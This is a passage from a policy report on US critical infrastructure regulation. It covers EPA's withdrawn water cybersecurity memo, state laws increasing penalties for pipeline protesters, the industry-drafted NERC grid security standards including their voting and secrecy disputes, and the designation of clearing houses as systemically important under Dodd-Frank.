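On 3 March 2023 EPA tried to regulate water systems' cybersecurity through an existing inspection, the "sanitary survey". State officials survey each public water system every few years, checking its wells, pumps, treatment and records. In a memorandum, EPA said existing regulations required states to include in these surveys the cybersecurity of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and chemical dosing. States could use an equivalent process instead. The requirement would have reached small systems that the 2018 act left out.

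The water associations had already asked EPA to drop the idea in a letter that January. NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023), from the association for public wastewater utilities, says the associations expected the approach to be ineffective and burdensome for utilities and states. Their objection had some merit, since state inspectors mostly know about water treatment, and TSA's experience with pipelines suggests that generalists get little from a cybersecurity review.

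Iowa, Arkansas and Missouri sued on 17 April in the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, and the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association joined the challenge. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the states argued that the memorandum was really a new rule, which EPA could not issue without public notice. The associations argued that EPA had bypassed the process Congress had set up for water security (AWWA 2023). TSA had also skipped public notice with its pipeline directives, but a statute let it do so in an emergency, whereas EPA relied only on its own reading of existing regulations.

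Iowa's political argument was about cost. *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023), from ASDWA, the association of state drinking water officials, quotes a statement by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, that the government was hurting small towns by making water bills more expensive. Small systems do face higher costs per household. A $20,000 upgrade costs $40 per household in a system with 500 customers and 20 cents in one with 100,000. But changing a default password costs almost nothing, and a mandate limited to such basic measures would have been harder to attack on cost.

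The court suspended the memorandum on 12 July 2023, and EPA withdrew it on 11 October, before the court had decided the case. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (2023), Radhika Fox, head of EPA's water office, wrote that attacks on water systems were frequent and that EPA would encourage states to check cybersecurity voluntarily. In *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023), the Iowa Attorney General welcomed the withdrawal as a relief for small and rural systems.

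### What inspectors found afterwards

EPA kept its power to enforce the 2018 act and used it more. In May 2024 it announced that more than 70 per cent of the utilities it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements of the act. Some had left sections out of their assessments or emergency plans. Inspectors also found utilities that had never changed default passwords, let all staff share one login, or left former employees with access.

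The figure probably overstates how many utilities are in danger, since an incomplete document counts as a violation and EPA did not choose the utilities at random. It still reflects badly on a system based on self-certification. Later that year EPA's inspector general scanned the internet-facing systems of 1,062 utilities serving about 193 million people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, which serve about 27 million.

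Neither exercise provides much information about the smallest systems, which the 2018 act does not cover. Hackers have attacked small systems too. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a device controlling water pressure for the utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which switched to manual operation. They targeted an Israeli-made controller that many utilities had left on its default password. In January 2024 hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of about 5,000 people.

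Neither attack did serious harm, but small utilities buy the same commercial equipment, so a method that works on one may work on hundreds. Few have staff who would notice an intruder waiting quietly in their systems, as the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon have done in American infrastructure. Small utilities are also the least able to replace the free federal help that CISA has been cutting back.

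Cyber incidents affected water utilities in at least seven states in the summer of 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation*, a consultant's blog. By then Congress had two competing bills. One would give EPA direct authority over cybersecurity, while the other would have the government certify a standards body led by the water sector, an arrangement already used for the electric grid. AWWA has supported the second approach, so at least part of the industry that fought the 2023 memorandum will accept binding rules if it has a large role in writing them.

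### Heavier penalties for protesters

Pipelines also show how the idea of critical infrastructure can affect people who own none of it. In October 2016, during the mass protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline near the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota, activists elsewhere forced five crude oil pipelines in four states to shut down. The next March, others used blowtorches to cut holes in empty stretches of Dakota Access. GAO found that federal agencies worked with companies to address the sabotage through the oil and gas sector council.

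State legislatures responded with new criminal laws. Oklahoma's, which it passed in May 2017, became the best-known model. It sets three levels of punishment for people who enter a "critical infrastructure facility" without permission:

| Conduct | Offence | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Wilfully entering the property | Misdemeanour | Fine of at least $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both |
| Entering with intent to damage the facility, or to "impede or inhibit" its operations | Felony | Fine of at least $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both |
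| Wilfully damaging or tampering with equipment | Felony | Fine of at least $100,000, up to ten years in prison, or both |

An organisation that conspires with someone convicted under the law faces a fine ten times as large, so at least $1 million if there is damage. Supporters of the law could argue that tampering with pipes full of flammable liquid is dangerous. The middle level is the most worrying for protesters, because a peaceful sit-in that blocks work at a compressor station could be a felony even if nobody breaks anything. The clause on organisations may also discourage groups from helping with a protest in case some participants break the law.

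Oklahoma's law lists types of facility, such as refineries, power stations, water treatment plants and the above-ground parts of pipelines, and protects any that have a fence or clear warning signs. The federal definition is based on how much harm the loss of a system would do. Oklahoma's law has no such test, so a minor site gets the same protection as a vital one.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, through which conservative legislators and companies draft model bills, based a template on Oklahoma's law. At least 18 states passed laws of this general kind between 2017 and 2022, and some lawmakers have since tried to cover data centres too. Older laws could already punish sabotage, and a North Dakota court used them to send one of the October 2016 activists to prison for closing a valve.

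Courts have limited one of the related laws but not the general approach. In 2019 South Dakota, expecting protests against the Keystone XL pipeline, passed a law letting the state sue people who encouraged a riot, even if they took no part in it. A federal judge blocked much of the law that September, finding that it probably violated the right to free speech. The state settled within weeks, agreeing not to enforce the disputed parts, and legislators passed a narrower version in 2020.

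In 2018 Louisiana added pipelines, including those under construction, to its list of critical infrastructure, making unauthorised entry punishable by up to five years in prison. Police soon arrested more than a dozen people over protests against the Bayou Bridge oil pipeline. Some were arrested on land where a state court later found the pipeline company had itself been trespassing. Three of those arrested, including a journalist, challenged the law in federal court as too vague and a threat to free speech. The local prosecutor dropped the charges in 2021, but the law has survived the challenge.

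## The electric grid: binding standards written with the industry

Electric power companies have had permanent, binding cybersecurity standards since 2008, while pipeline companies still work under temporary directives and water utilities mostly certify their own security. Breaking a standard can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit the government raises with inflation. Power companies help write the standards and vote on them.

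The grid's binding standards rest on section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in North American history. The energy sector's designation has little to do with them. The Department of Energy, the sector's lead agency, neither writes nor enforces the standards, and section 215 would bind power companies just as firmly if no president had ever designated energy a critical sector.

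### From voluntary guidelines to federal law

For decades power companies managed reliability themselves. In *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, a law review article critical of the present system, Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) trace that system's origins to a 1965 blackout in the Northeast that lasted about 13 hours. When Congress considered a bill to expand federal oversight in 1967, utilities argued that they would be better critics of their own work. In June 1968 twelve regional organisations founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary criteria for the industry.

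Voluntary reliability standards made some sense while each utility had a local monopoly. Customers who lost power knew whom to blame, and state regulators let utilities earn a profit on equipment that prevented outages. In the 1990s Congress and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, opened the lines to competing generators. In parts of the country, companies could no longer count on recovering what they spent on reliability, and a local fault could spread quickly through a more connected grid. In 1998 a federal task force called the voluntary system "clearly unsustainable".

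Congress did not act until after August 2003, when a power line in Ohio touched a tree that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. The line shut down and its load moved to other wires, which overloaded and shut down too. An alarm failed, and poorly trained staff did not contain the problem. The blackout cut power to 52 million people in the United States and Canada, and nearly 100 died in New York City alone. Investigators blamed the companies but also found that NERC had no independence from the industry and no authority to enforce strong standards.

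Congress could have given the whole job to FERC, but NERC lobbied to keep its role and gain enforcement powers, and Congress largely agreed. FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organisation in July 2006 and made most of its voluntary standards mandatory. The security standards, which NERC calls Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, became mandatory in 2008.

### How a standard is made

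A new security standard goes through these steps:

1. A member of NERC asks for a standard, or FERC orders NERC to cover a topic.
2. A committee that the industry elects appoints volunteers, mostly from utilities and their suppliers, to write a draft.
3. Companies and others comment on the draft, and NERC's registered voters then ballot on it.
4. NERC's board of trustees adopts or rejects the result. It cannot change the text.
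5. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. The statute tells FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.
6. Regional bodies audit companies for NERC and propose penalties, which FERC can review. FERC can also enforce the standard itself.

According to Power Magazine, FERC cannot write a standard. It can tell NERC what a standard must achieve and reject a poor one, but the industry writes the first draft.

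A draft standard passes if at least 75 per cent of the voters in the pool respond and two thirds of the weighted vote is in favour. NERC divides voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and small customers, and averages the segments' shares of yes votes so that a large segment cannot outvote the others. In an example from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 members vote yes and 116 vote no, so 75 per cent are in favour. The average across the eight segments that cast votes is only 68.6 per cent, just enough to pass, because the largest segment has the highest share of yes votes but counts no more than the others.

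### From the Metcalf attack to an enforceable rule

Early on 16 April 2013, attackers cut telephone cables near Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation, outside San Jose, California, then fired rifles at its transformers for about 19 minutes. They disabled 17 transformers and caused more than $15 million of damage, but the company rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Investigators have never publicly identified the attackers.

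No NERC standard specifically required companies to protect substations from such an attack. FERC ordered one almost eleven months later, a month after the Wall Street Journal had brought the shooting to national attention and several senators had asked for mandatory rules.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 April 2013 | Attack on the Metcalf substation |
| 7 March 2014 | FERC orders NERC to file a standard within 90 days |
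| 23 May 2014 | NERC files the standard |
| 17 July 2014 | FERC proposes to approve it but seeks two changes |
| 20 November 2014 | FERC approves it and orders one of the changes |
| 14 July 2015 | FERC approves the corrected version |
| October 2015 | Companies must start to comply |

NERC met the deadline by shortening its usual periods for comments and voting. The standard, as described in FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), requires owners of large transmission substations to identify which of their sites could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures across the grid if an attack disabled them. An unaffiliated expert must check that list. The owners must then evaluate the threats to each critical site and carry out a security plan, and an outsider must review both. The same duties extend to the control centres that run those sites. An owner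 may reject the outsider's advice but must record its reasons.

FERC and the industry disagreed about how many sites the standard would reach. NERC's text covered only substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, and FERC worried that companies could use the vague word to leave important sites off their lists. NERC said it wanted to focus on failures that would spread beyond a local area. Some companies sided with FERC, including the utility Pepco, which feared that auditors would use the ambiguity to second-guess its decisions. FERC told NERC to remove the word or otherwise fix the problem, and NERC removed it, according to Balch & Bingham's *FERC Approves Reliability Standard CIP-014-2* (2015).

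FERC dropped the other change, which would have let government officials add sites to a company's list or remove them. After receiving comments, it decided that its power to audit and enforce would be enough. Each owner therefore makes its own list, as companies did in the pipeline programme, where many listed no critical sites. The grid version is considerably stronger because somebody independent checks each list and auditors can penalise a company for a careless one.

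What the standard should cover is still in dispute. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. FERC asked NERC to review the standard, and NERC concluded in 2023 that the standard did not need to cover more types of site. The Secure the Grid Coalition, a campaign group, asked FERC in its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023) to overrule the industry and order broader coverage within 90 days. NERC (2026) put a revised physical security standard on the agenda for adoption at its board's mid-year meeting in 2026.

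### The case for letting the industry draft

A badly written security rule can itself cause a blackout. Office computers can restart overnight to install an update, but many of the computers that control generators and substations must run around the clock. People who work with that equipment know which changes are dangerous. For *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), Sahin, Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 professionals who had drafted, applied or audited the CIP standards. One gave the example of "black start" generators, small plants that can restart a dead grid without outside power. If full compliance cost so much that owners closed these plants, the country would be less able to recover from an attack.

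Rules that the industry helped write also seem more likely to last. FERC had a permanent physical security standard 19 months after Metcalf, and the industry had voted for it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dropped its 2023 requirement for water systems, which the water associations had opposed, and TSA rewrote its tougher pipeline directive after a year of complaints. The difference is partly legal, since FERC had clear statutory authority and the EPA did not. But TSA also had clear authority, and its pipeline rules are still temporary.

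The American and Canadian grids are connected, but a rule that FERC wrote alone would apply only in the United States. NERC has agreements with all the Canadian provincial utility regulators, so companies on both sides of the border can work to similar standards. Utilities also have some reason to police each other, because one careless company can black out its neighbours, as FirstEnergy did in 2003.

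FERC limits the industry's control over the standards. It can set the topic and the deadline, and companies know that it may send back a weak draft. When FERC ordered a standard on monitoring networks for intruders, NERC produced it in about a year, according to several people interviewed by Sahin and colleagues. In August 2024, NERC's board used a special power for the first time to force progress on a standard that FERC had ordered for wind, solar and battery equipment, after members had voted down drafts.

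### Who has the votes

Macey and colleagues think the industry's control is still too strong. NERC's rules let a company vote in every segment for which it qualifies. A large traditional utility may own transmission lines and power plants and also sell electricity to households, which gives it three votes. It may also have influence through the regional grid operators and reliability bodies, which have their own segments. Macey and colleagues conclude that big utilities have voting power in as many as five of the ten segments, which gives them a practical veto.

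In NERC's 2023 voting membership, transmission owners, generators, retail suppliers, power marketers and small distribution utilities each had more than 30 voters. Large customers had five, and small customers and government bodies had three each. A segment with fewer than ten voters has its weight reduced in proportion, so if everyone had voted, customers and governments together would have held about 14 per cent of the weighted vote. Transmission owners, generators and retail suppliers would have held about 39 per cent, enough to block any standard. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) says that no single interest category should be able to defeat a proposal. That may be true of each segment separately, but it offers little protection when the same companies belong to several segments.

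Most of the article's complaints concern new competitors, such as renewable energy producers, rather than security. The strongest evidence of capture on security is the treatment of small sites. The CIP standards grade computer systems as high, medium or low impact according to how much harm their loss could do to the grid. Owners of high- and medium-impact systems must follow detailed rules, while owners of low-impact systems have had to meet only a few basic ones. One interviewee told Sahin and colleagues that some people from utilities with low-impact systems volunteered as drafters only to keep those systems out of new rules. Only four of the 22 interviewees raised such conflicts of interest, but critics of self-regulation would expect this kind of behaviour.

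The exemption can also be defended on its merits, because small utilities have few staff and, as the black start example shows, a costly rule could backfire. But many minor sites together may matter as much as a major one. FERC has pushed NERC to tighten the low-impact rules in stages, so the industry has delayed stronger rules more than it has prevented them.

*Beyond regulatory capture*, by Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg, uses the history of the grid's cyber standards to question the idea of capture. They argue that most studies of capture treat expertise as neutral knowledge, created outside politics, that a regulator could acquire if the industry did not stand in the way. In their view, regulation helps to create expertise, as people with different values and ways of knowing negotiate over what counts as risk and protection. Grid security fits this description fairly well. Computer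 security specialists and power engineers knew little about each other's fields. Sahin and colleagues cite research finding that work on the standards helped to bridge the two groups, though 16 of their interviewees still complained about auditors who did not understand industrial equipment.

This is a good reason to doubt that FERC could write better standards by hiring a few hundred engineers. But companies can supply real knowledge and still use it to favour themselves, so the public may not get a fair deal from the negotiation. The physical security standard suggests a mixed result, since FERC prevailed on the word "widespread" but did not get the power to change companies' lists. *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, argues that Congress should give FERC more authority to write and enforce standards. That would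 reduce the utilities' veto, but FERC would still depend on them for much of what it needed to know.

### Hiding the names of violators

NERC publishes the names of companies that break its ordinary operating standards, such as those on trimming trees. But for years it removed company names from the penalty notices it published for security violations. According to S&P Global (2020), it did so because disclosure could expose weaknesses to an attacker.

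The names of penalised companies sometimes became public even when they had been withheld. In 2018, after the grid security campaigner Michael Mabee filed a public records request, FERC identified Pacific Gas and Electric as the company behind a $2.7 million penalty over sensitive data that a contractor had left exposed online. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against an unnamed group of companies for 127 violations, 13 of which it rated as serious. News organisations soon identified the group as Duke Energy, one of the country's largest utilities. The fine was a record for security violations, but it was about 0.04 per cent of Duke's annual revenue of roughly $25 billion. One interviewee told Sahin and colleagues that it "definitely got the industry's attention", but could not say whether the amount was too much or too little.

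That August the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed in a joint white paper that each penalty notice have a public cover letter giving the company's name, the standards it had violated and the size of the fine, while the technical details stayed private. The Joint Trade Associations (2019), which included the lobby for investor-owned utilities, pointed out that this would change the practice of keeping names private. The ISO/RTO Council (2019), which represents regional grid operators, suggested a compromise that would have left the standards out of the public letter, exempted minor cases and kept the name private until the company had exhausted its appeals. Under this plan, a company could also have asked NERC to withhold its name in unusual circumstances.

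FERC and NERC dropped that compromise in a second white paper in September 2020, after what the law firm Morgan Lewis (2020) called "significant pushback from the regulated community". Instead, all information about security violations would become confidential, so outsiders who had asked for names also lost the anonymous notices.

The legal basis was a 2015 statute that exempts sensitive information about the electric system from public records requests. The grid needed its own exemption because the protected information programme at the Department of Homeland Security covers only information that companies volunteer, and reporting a violation to an enforcer is not voluntary.

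Mabee had sued FERC in 2019 to get more of the names. He also asked the Department of Energy for its staff's correspondence about the first white paper. The Department of Energy (2021) sent him a partial response in August 2021, eleven months after FERC and NERC had settled the question. A campaigner complained in a letter published by the Secure the Grid Coalition (2019) that the public, investors, Congress and other regulators were getting inadequate and misleading information about threats to the grid.

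Some secrecy about the grid is necessary. In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported that a FERC analysis had found that losing just nine substations on a hot day could black out most of the country, and there is no need to publish that list. The case for hiding the name of a company that has already fixed its violations is much weaker. There is no public sign that naming Duke or Pacific Gas and Electric led to an attack, although such an attack might also stay secret. Withholding names also leaves the state regulators who set a utility's rates, and the customers who pay them, with no easy way to learn that the company neglected its defences. The industry's influence is easier to see in the decision to withhold names than in the standards themselves.

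### Compliance and paperwork

The secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the standards work. Since 2020 outsiders have been unable to read the individual cases, so the best public evidence comes from people inside the system. All 22 professionals interviewed by Sahin and colleagues in 2024 thought the standards gave the industry a baseline of security. Seventeen considered fines essential for compliance, and 12 thought existing penalties did not deter enough. Earlier research cited in the study also credits the standards with improving procedures and awareness. Clark-Ginsberg's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* makes the more modest claim that imperfect regulation may still improve how companies manage risk.

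Interviewees complained mostly about box-ticking. Companies must review software updates every 35 days, and one interviewee called sorting security patches from ordinary ones "the number one, waste of time". Another said that a company could do its patching and change management with 99.9 per cent success and still have a violation to report. The password rules date from a time when experts favoured short, complicated passwords that people change often. An interviewee who has worked as an auditor said the rules do not allow the longer, simpler passphrases that specialists now prefer.

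Seventeen interviewees said the most frequently violated standards were those on network perimeters, system security and configuration changes. These standards need constant attention and have tight deadlines, so a high count of violations for them may reflect the number of small tasks companies have to record rather than the number of security gaps.

Audits take up a lot of staff time. One consultant recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Sixteen interviewees said some utilities pulled people away from operations and maintenance to prepare, and ten thought the effort was out of proportion to its security value. Most interviewees had worked on compliance inside utilities, so they had an interest in lighter audits. But several had also been auditors, and the interviewees agreed on the burden more than people with a range of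 jobs usually would.

Binding rules can also discourage companies from sharing information. NERC runs the electricity industry's sharing centre and keeps it separate from its enforcement staff, so that companies can report threats without fear of a fine. But companies must also report attempted break-ins, and every interviewee said the definition of a reportable incident was unclear. One pointed out that systems face hundreds or thousands of attempts a day, so a company could "report a bunch of noises" or report nothing. Eight said companies held back because they did not trust the agencies or know what would happen after a report. Voluntary partnerships have the same problem, as the oil and gas companies showed in 2025, but electricity companies report to bodies that can also impose penalties.

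### Volt Typhoon in Littleton

The most worrying known intrusion at an American power company was at one of the smallest, Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments in Massachusetts, which serves two towns with about 15,000 residents. In November 2023 the FBI told the utility that hackers had broken into its network. They belonged to Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group backed by the Chinese government. Dragos, a security company that worked with the utility, found that they had been there for more than 300 days. They had been looking for information about where the utility's equipment was and how the utility operated it.

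Salt Typhoon broke into phone companies to spy, but Volt Typhoon seems to have had a different purpose, since a town's electricity department holds few secrets worth stealing. In February 2024 American security agencies said Volt Typhoon was positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure if the United States and China came into conflict. They had found it in the networks of energy, communications, transport and water organisations, and in some cases it had kept its access for at least five years. The hackers mostly use ordinary administrative tools already on a network, so antivirus software has little to detect.

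The CIP standards were poorly suited to catching such an intruder because they concentrated on keeping attackers outside a protected perimeter, and their strictest parts did not apply to small systems. The intrusion is one case, and the FBI found it, so it is not a fair test of how well the stricter rules work at large utilities. But it undermines the assumption that foreign governments would ignore a utility because it is small.

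FERC had already begun to respond to both weaknesses. In January 2023 it ordered NERC to write the standard on monitoring inside networks, partly because of the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers had spread malicious code through a trusted software update. The standard, which FERC approved in June 2025, requires companies to look for unusual activity within their protected networks. They have until late 2028 to comply at their main control centres and longer at other sites. The standard covers high-impact systems and some medium-impact ones, so it leaves out small utilities. FERC also told NERC to extend the monitoring to some systems outside the perimeter, and the extended version was on the NERC board's agenda in mid-2026.

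Small sites have their own, lighter rules. In March 2023 FERC approved a requirement that owners of low-impact systems be able to detect and shut off suppliers' remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) connects the requirement to concern about coordinated attacks on scattered targets. In March 2026 FERC went further and approved a standard requiring those owners to verify remote users' identities, protect their login details and watch for malicious traffic (FERC, 2026). A similar standard might have shortened the intrusion at Littleton, but only if the utility had someone to read the alerts.

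Updates to the standards can be slow without pressure from FERC. NERC began work in 2016 on rules for virtualisation, which means running several virtual computers on one machine. FERC approved them in March 2026, and Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives their effective date as 1 April 2028. The draft also included the phrase "per system capability", which would have let a company, rather than the enforcer, judge when its equipment could not meet a requirement and an exception applied. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) records concerns about that wording.

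NERC has accepted that its process is too slow. A task force examined how it starts, drafts and votes on standards, and NERC (2025) published the initial findings. The board approved the task force's recommendations in February 2026, according to Mitchell's *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*. Faster drafting would help with new threats, but it would not extend the standards to every utility. Section 215 covers the high-voltage system that moves power in bulk, while the states regulate the local lines that carry it to homes. Much of what a town utility like Littleton's owns is on the local side.

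## Clearing houses and payment systems since 2012

The strictest rules in finance, like those for the electric grid, do not depend on the list of critical sectors. Financial services is one of the 16 sectors, but the largest clearing houses are examined yearly and have accounts at the central bank because of a separate law, Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Title VIII lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of federal regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, designate individual "financial market utilities" as systemically important. Financial market utilities are systems that transfer, clear or settle payments and trades among financial institutions. Designated companies take on binding duties without any further act of Congress.

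### A trade that goes wrong

Suppose firm A agrees to buy wheat from firm B in three months for $100 million. Each would normally have to worry that the other might fail before then. A clearing house removes that worry by replacing their contract with two new ones, in which it buys the wheat from B and sells it to A at the same price. In return, each firm hands over a deposit, called margin, of perhaps $5 million and pays perhaps $1 million into a default fund that all the members share.

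The next day the price falls to $92 million and A goes bankrupt. The clearing house must still pay B $100 million for the wheat but can resell it for only $92 million, a loss of $8 million. It covers this first with A's $5 million margin and A's $1 million share of the fund, then with perhaps $500,000 of its own capital. The other members' contributions cover the last $1.5 million, so B is paid in full.

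The system fails if losses exceed all these layers, because the clearing house then cannot pay firms that have done nothing wrong. Their trades also stop cancelling out. A bank that is due $100 million on one trade and owes $90 million on another normally receives only the $10 million difference from the clearing house. Without the clearing house, it has to find $90 million and hope that the $100 million arrives. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Designation of Systemically Important Financial Market Utilities* (2012) reports that this netting reduced $1,100 trillion of trades to $230 trillion of obligations at the main clearer of US Treasury securities in 2011.

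Failure would also spread because the same large banks belong to most of the clearing houses, and a bank that lost money at one might miss its payments at the others. Companies outside finance would suffer too. The Council's example was livestock producers, some of whom might stop producing if they could not use futures to fix a price in advance.

Clearing houses also depend on ordinary banks to move cash. Leo Melamed, who led the Chicago Mercantile Exchange during the crash of October 1987, later recalled that its clearing house was about $400 million short the next morning. By his account, it opened on time only because a commercial bank agreed at the last minute to cover the gap.

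### The eight firms

The Council wrote to eight firms on 22 May 2012 to propose designating them and gave them 30 days to ask for a hearing. None did, and on 18 July the Council voted unanimously to designate all eight. The table gives each firm's market position at that time and its lead supervisor: the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and most swaps.

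| Firm | Position in 2011–12 | Lead supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The Clearing House Payments Company | Runs CHIPS, the only private US system settling large dollar payments throughout the day; $1.6 trillion a day | Federal Reserve |
| CLS Bank International | Settled 68% of currency trades, by value, in the currencies and products it handled | Federal Reserve |
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) | Cleared 96% of US futures and options on futures | CFTC |
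| ICE Clear Credit | Cleared about 66% of trades between its members in the North American credit default swaps it accepted | CFTC |
| The Depository Trust Company (DTC) | Held $39.5 trillion of securities, including nearly all US shares and corporate bonds | SEC |
| Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) | Only clearing house for US Treasury securities | SEC |
| National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) | Cleared nearly all stock trades between brokers | SEC |
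| Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) | Only clearing house for listed stock options | SEC |

DTC, FICC and NSCC have the same parent company, which is owned by the firms that use it and charges them largely at cost. CME and ICE Clear Credit belong to publicly traded companies.

The clearing houses did not object to designation, but the insurer MetLife did. The Council designated it as systemically important in 2014 under another part of the same act. MetLife sued, and won in 2016. For MetLife, designation meant a new regulator and tougher rules, with little in return. The clearing houses already had federal regulators and stood to gain privileges from the central bank.

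### Privileges and duties

The main privilege of designation is an account at a Federal Reserve Bank that can earn interest. Most of the money in it belongs to members, who posted it as margin. Banks routinely have such accounts, but clearing houses had generally kept their cash at commercial banks. The Council warned in 2012 that the failure of one of those banks, especially the one where CME concentrated its money, could bring CME down, a risk that cash at the central bank does not carry.

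Designated firms had to wait for accounts at the Federal Reserve. The Fed set the conditions for them in December 2013 (Federal Reserve, 2013), and CME opened one in 2016, at first only for margin that members posted on their own trades (CME Clearing, *Interest paid on US Dollar (USD) cash balances held at CME Inc*, 2016).

The other privilege is the possibility of emergency credit from the Federal Reserve.

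In exchange, the firms must meet standards covering margin, financial resources, members' defaults and recovery from disruption. The U.S. Code sets out the supervision:

- The lead supervisor examines each firm at least once a year and can also examine outside companies that provide services integral to it.
- A firm must give 60 days' notice of any change that could materially affect its risks. It cannot go ahead if the supervisor objects, and the supervisor can take another 60 days over a novel or complex proposal.
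- In an emergency a firm may make the change first, but it must notify the supervisor within 24 hours.
- The supervisor has the same enforcement powers that bank regulators have over an insured bank.

Title VIII also gave the Federal Reserve a larger role, the Congressional Research Service noted. The Federal Reserve leads supervision of only two of the eight firms, but the SEC and CFTC must consult it before deciding on changes at the others. It can join their examinations and recommend enforcement. If either agency rejects a recommendation, the Federal Reserve can ask the Council for a binding decision. No lead agency in the pipeline or telephone sectors faces comparable pressure from another regulator.

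### Did the status entrench the firms?

The eight firms were already dominant in 2012, since regulators designated them for their importance. The question is whether designation made them harder to challenge.

Their Federal Reserve accounts gave the clearing houses a commercial advantage. In 2013 Finadium, a securities finance research firm, suggested that paying a relatively high rate on members' cash could help American clearing houses compete. It guessed that they would keep 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points of the interest, or perhaps 0.1. By 2023 CME was paying members the Federal Reserve's rate less 0.25 points (CME Clearing, 2023), a deduction that would bring in $125 million a year on $50 billion of cash. CME Clearing's *Change in Interest Rate on USD Cash Balances* (2020) shows that CME cut the deduction to 0.02 points in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve's rate fell so low that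 the full deduction would have left members with a negative return.

Designated firms held $204 billion at the Federal Reserve at the end of 2025, up from about $152 billion a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Monetary Authority; Checkable Deposits Due to Designated Financial Market Utilities (DFMU)*. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2024) puts all clearing houses' cash and deposits at $168 billion at the end of 2023, when designated firms held about $149 billion at the Federal Reserve. Clearing houses therefore seem to keep most of their cash there.

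A new clearing house does not qualify for a Federal Reserve account under Title VIII until the Council designates it. This requirement could protect established firms, although the act allows the Council to designate a firm that is only "likely to become" systemically important.

Designation has not guaranteed success. CME stopped clearing credit default swaps in 2018, leaving most of that market to ICE Clear Credit, which is also designated. In dollar interest rate swaps, CME has remained far behind LCH, a London clearing house that the Council has not designated. LCH has central bank backing in Britain, but its lead still suggests that members care more about being able to offset their trades in one place than about whether the clearing house has a Federal Reserve account. That advantage would favour large clearing houses even without Title VIII.

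### Rivals in the Treasury market

FICC was still the only clearing house for Treasury securities more than a decade after its designation. On 13 December 2023, the SEC adopted a rule requiring much more Treasury trading to go through clearing houses.

When the SEC adopted the rule, it estimated that at least 80 per cent of ordinary Treasury trading was not centrally cleared, along with 70 to 80 per cent of the market for repos, which are short-term loans secured on Treasury securities. The rule takes effect for eligible ordinary trades on 31 December 2026 and for eligible repos on 30 June 2027.

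The new business expected from the SEC's Treasury clearing mandate attracted competitors to FICC, which could otherwise have had a large captive market. ICE Clear Credit won approval in February 2026, and its parent, Intercontinental Exchange, called it the first alternative venue for clearing Treasuries (*ICE Clear Credit's Treasury Clearing Service Receives SEC Approval*, 2026). It planned to add repos by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *NYSE Owner ICE Gets SEC Approval for Treasury Clearinghouse* (2026).

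CME's route took longer. It created a separate company, which applied in December 2024 and got approval a year later. Every comment letter either backed the application or supported more clearing agencies in general, according to the SEC's *Order Granting an Application for Registration as a Clearing Agency* (2025). EconoTimes' *CME Group Launches Treasury Clearing Agency Ahead of U.S. Mandate* (2026) reported that the new company opened on 7 December 2026.

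Approval to clear Treasuries did not automatically bring CME customers. *CME faces battle for clients after Treasuries clearing approval* (Pielichata, 2025) reported that some members were not ready to commit to CME's planned start in 2026, and that FICC was improving its own service. CME and FICC are also partners, letting members offset the risks of futures at CME against Treasuries at FICC, which reduces the margin they must post. *Clearers face heavy lift on CME-FICC cross-margin service* (Pielichata, 2026) reported that extending this arrangement to members' clients has been difficult, partly because firms must register with two regulators and cannot be sure how the clearing houses would close out a failed client's trades.

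The SEC has since narrowed the mandate. According to *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), an order of late October lets large banks' foreign desks keep some repos with foreign clients out of clearing, up to a limit that starts at 25 per cent in mid-2027 and falls to 10 per cent after June 2030.

Designation therefore did not preserve FICC's monopoly, but both challengers belong to groups that already owned a designated clearing house. Those groups had members, risk systems and long experience of federal supervision, all of which a start-up would have had to acquire.

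### The options clearing capital plan

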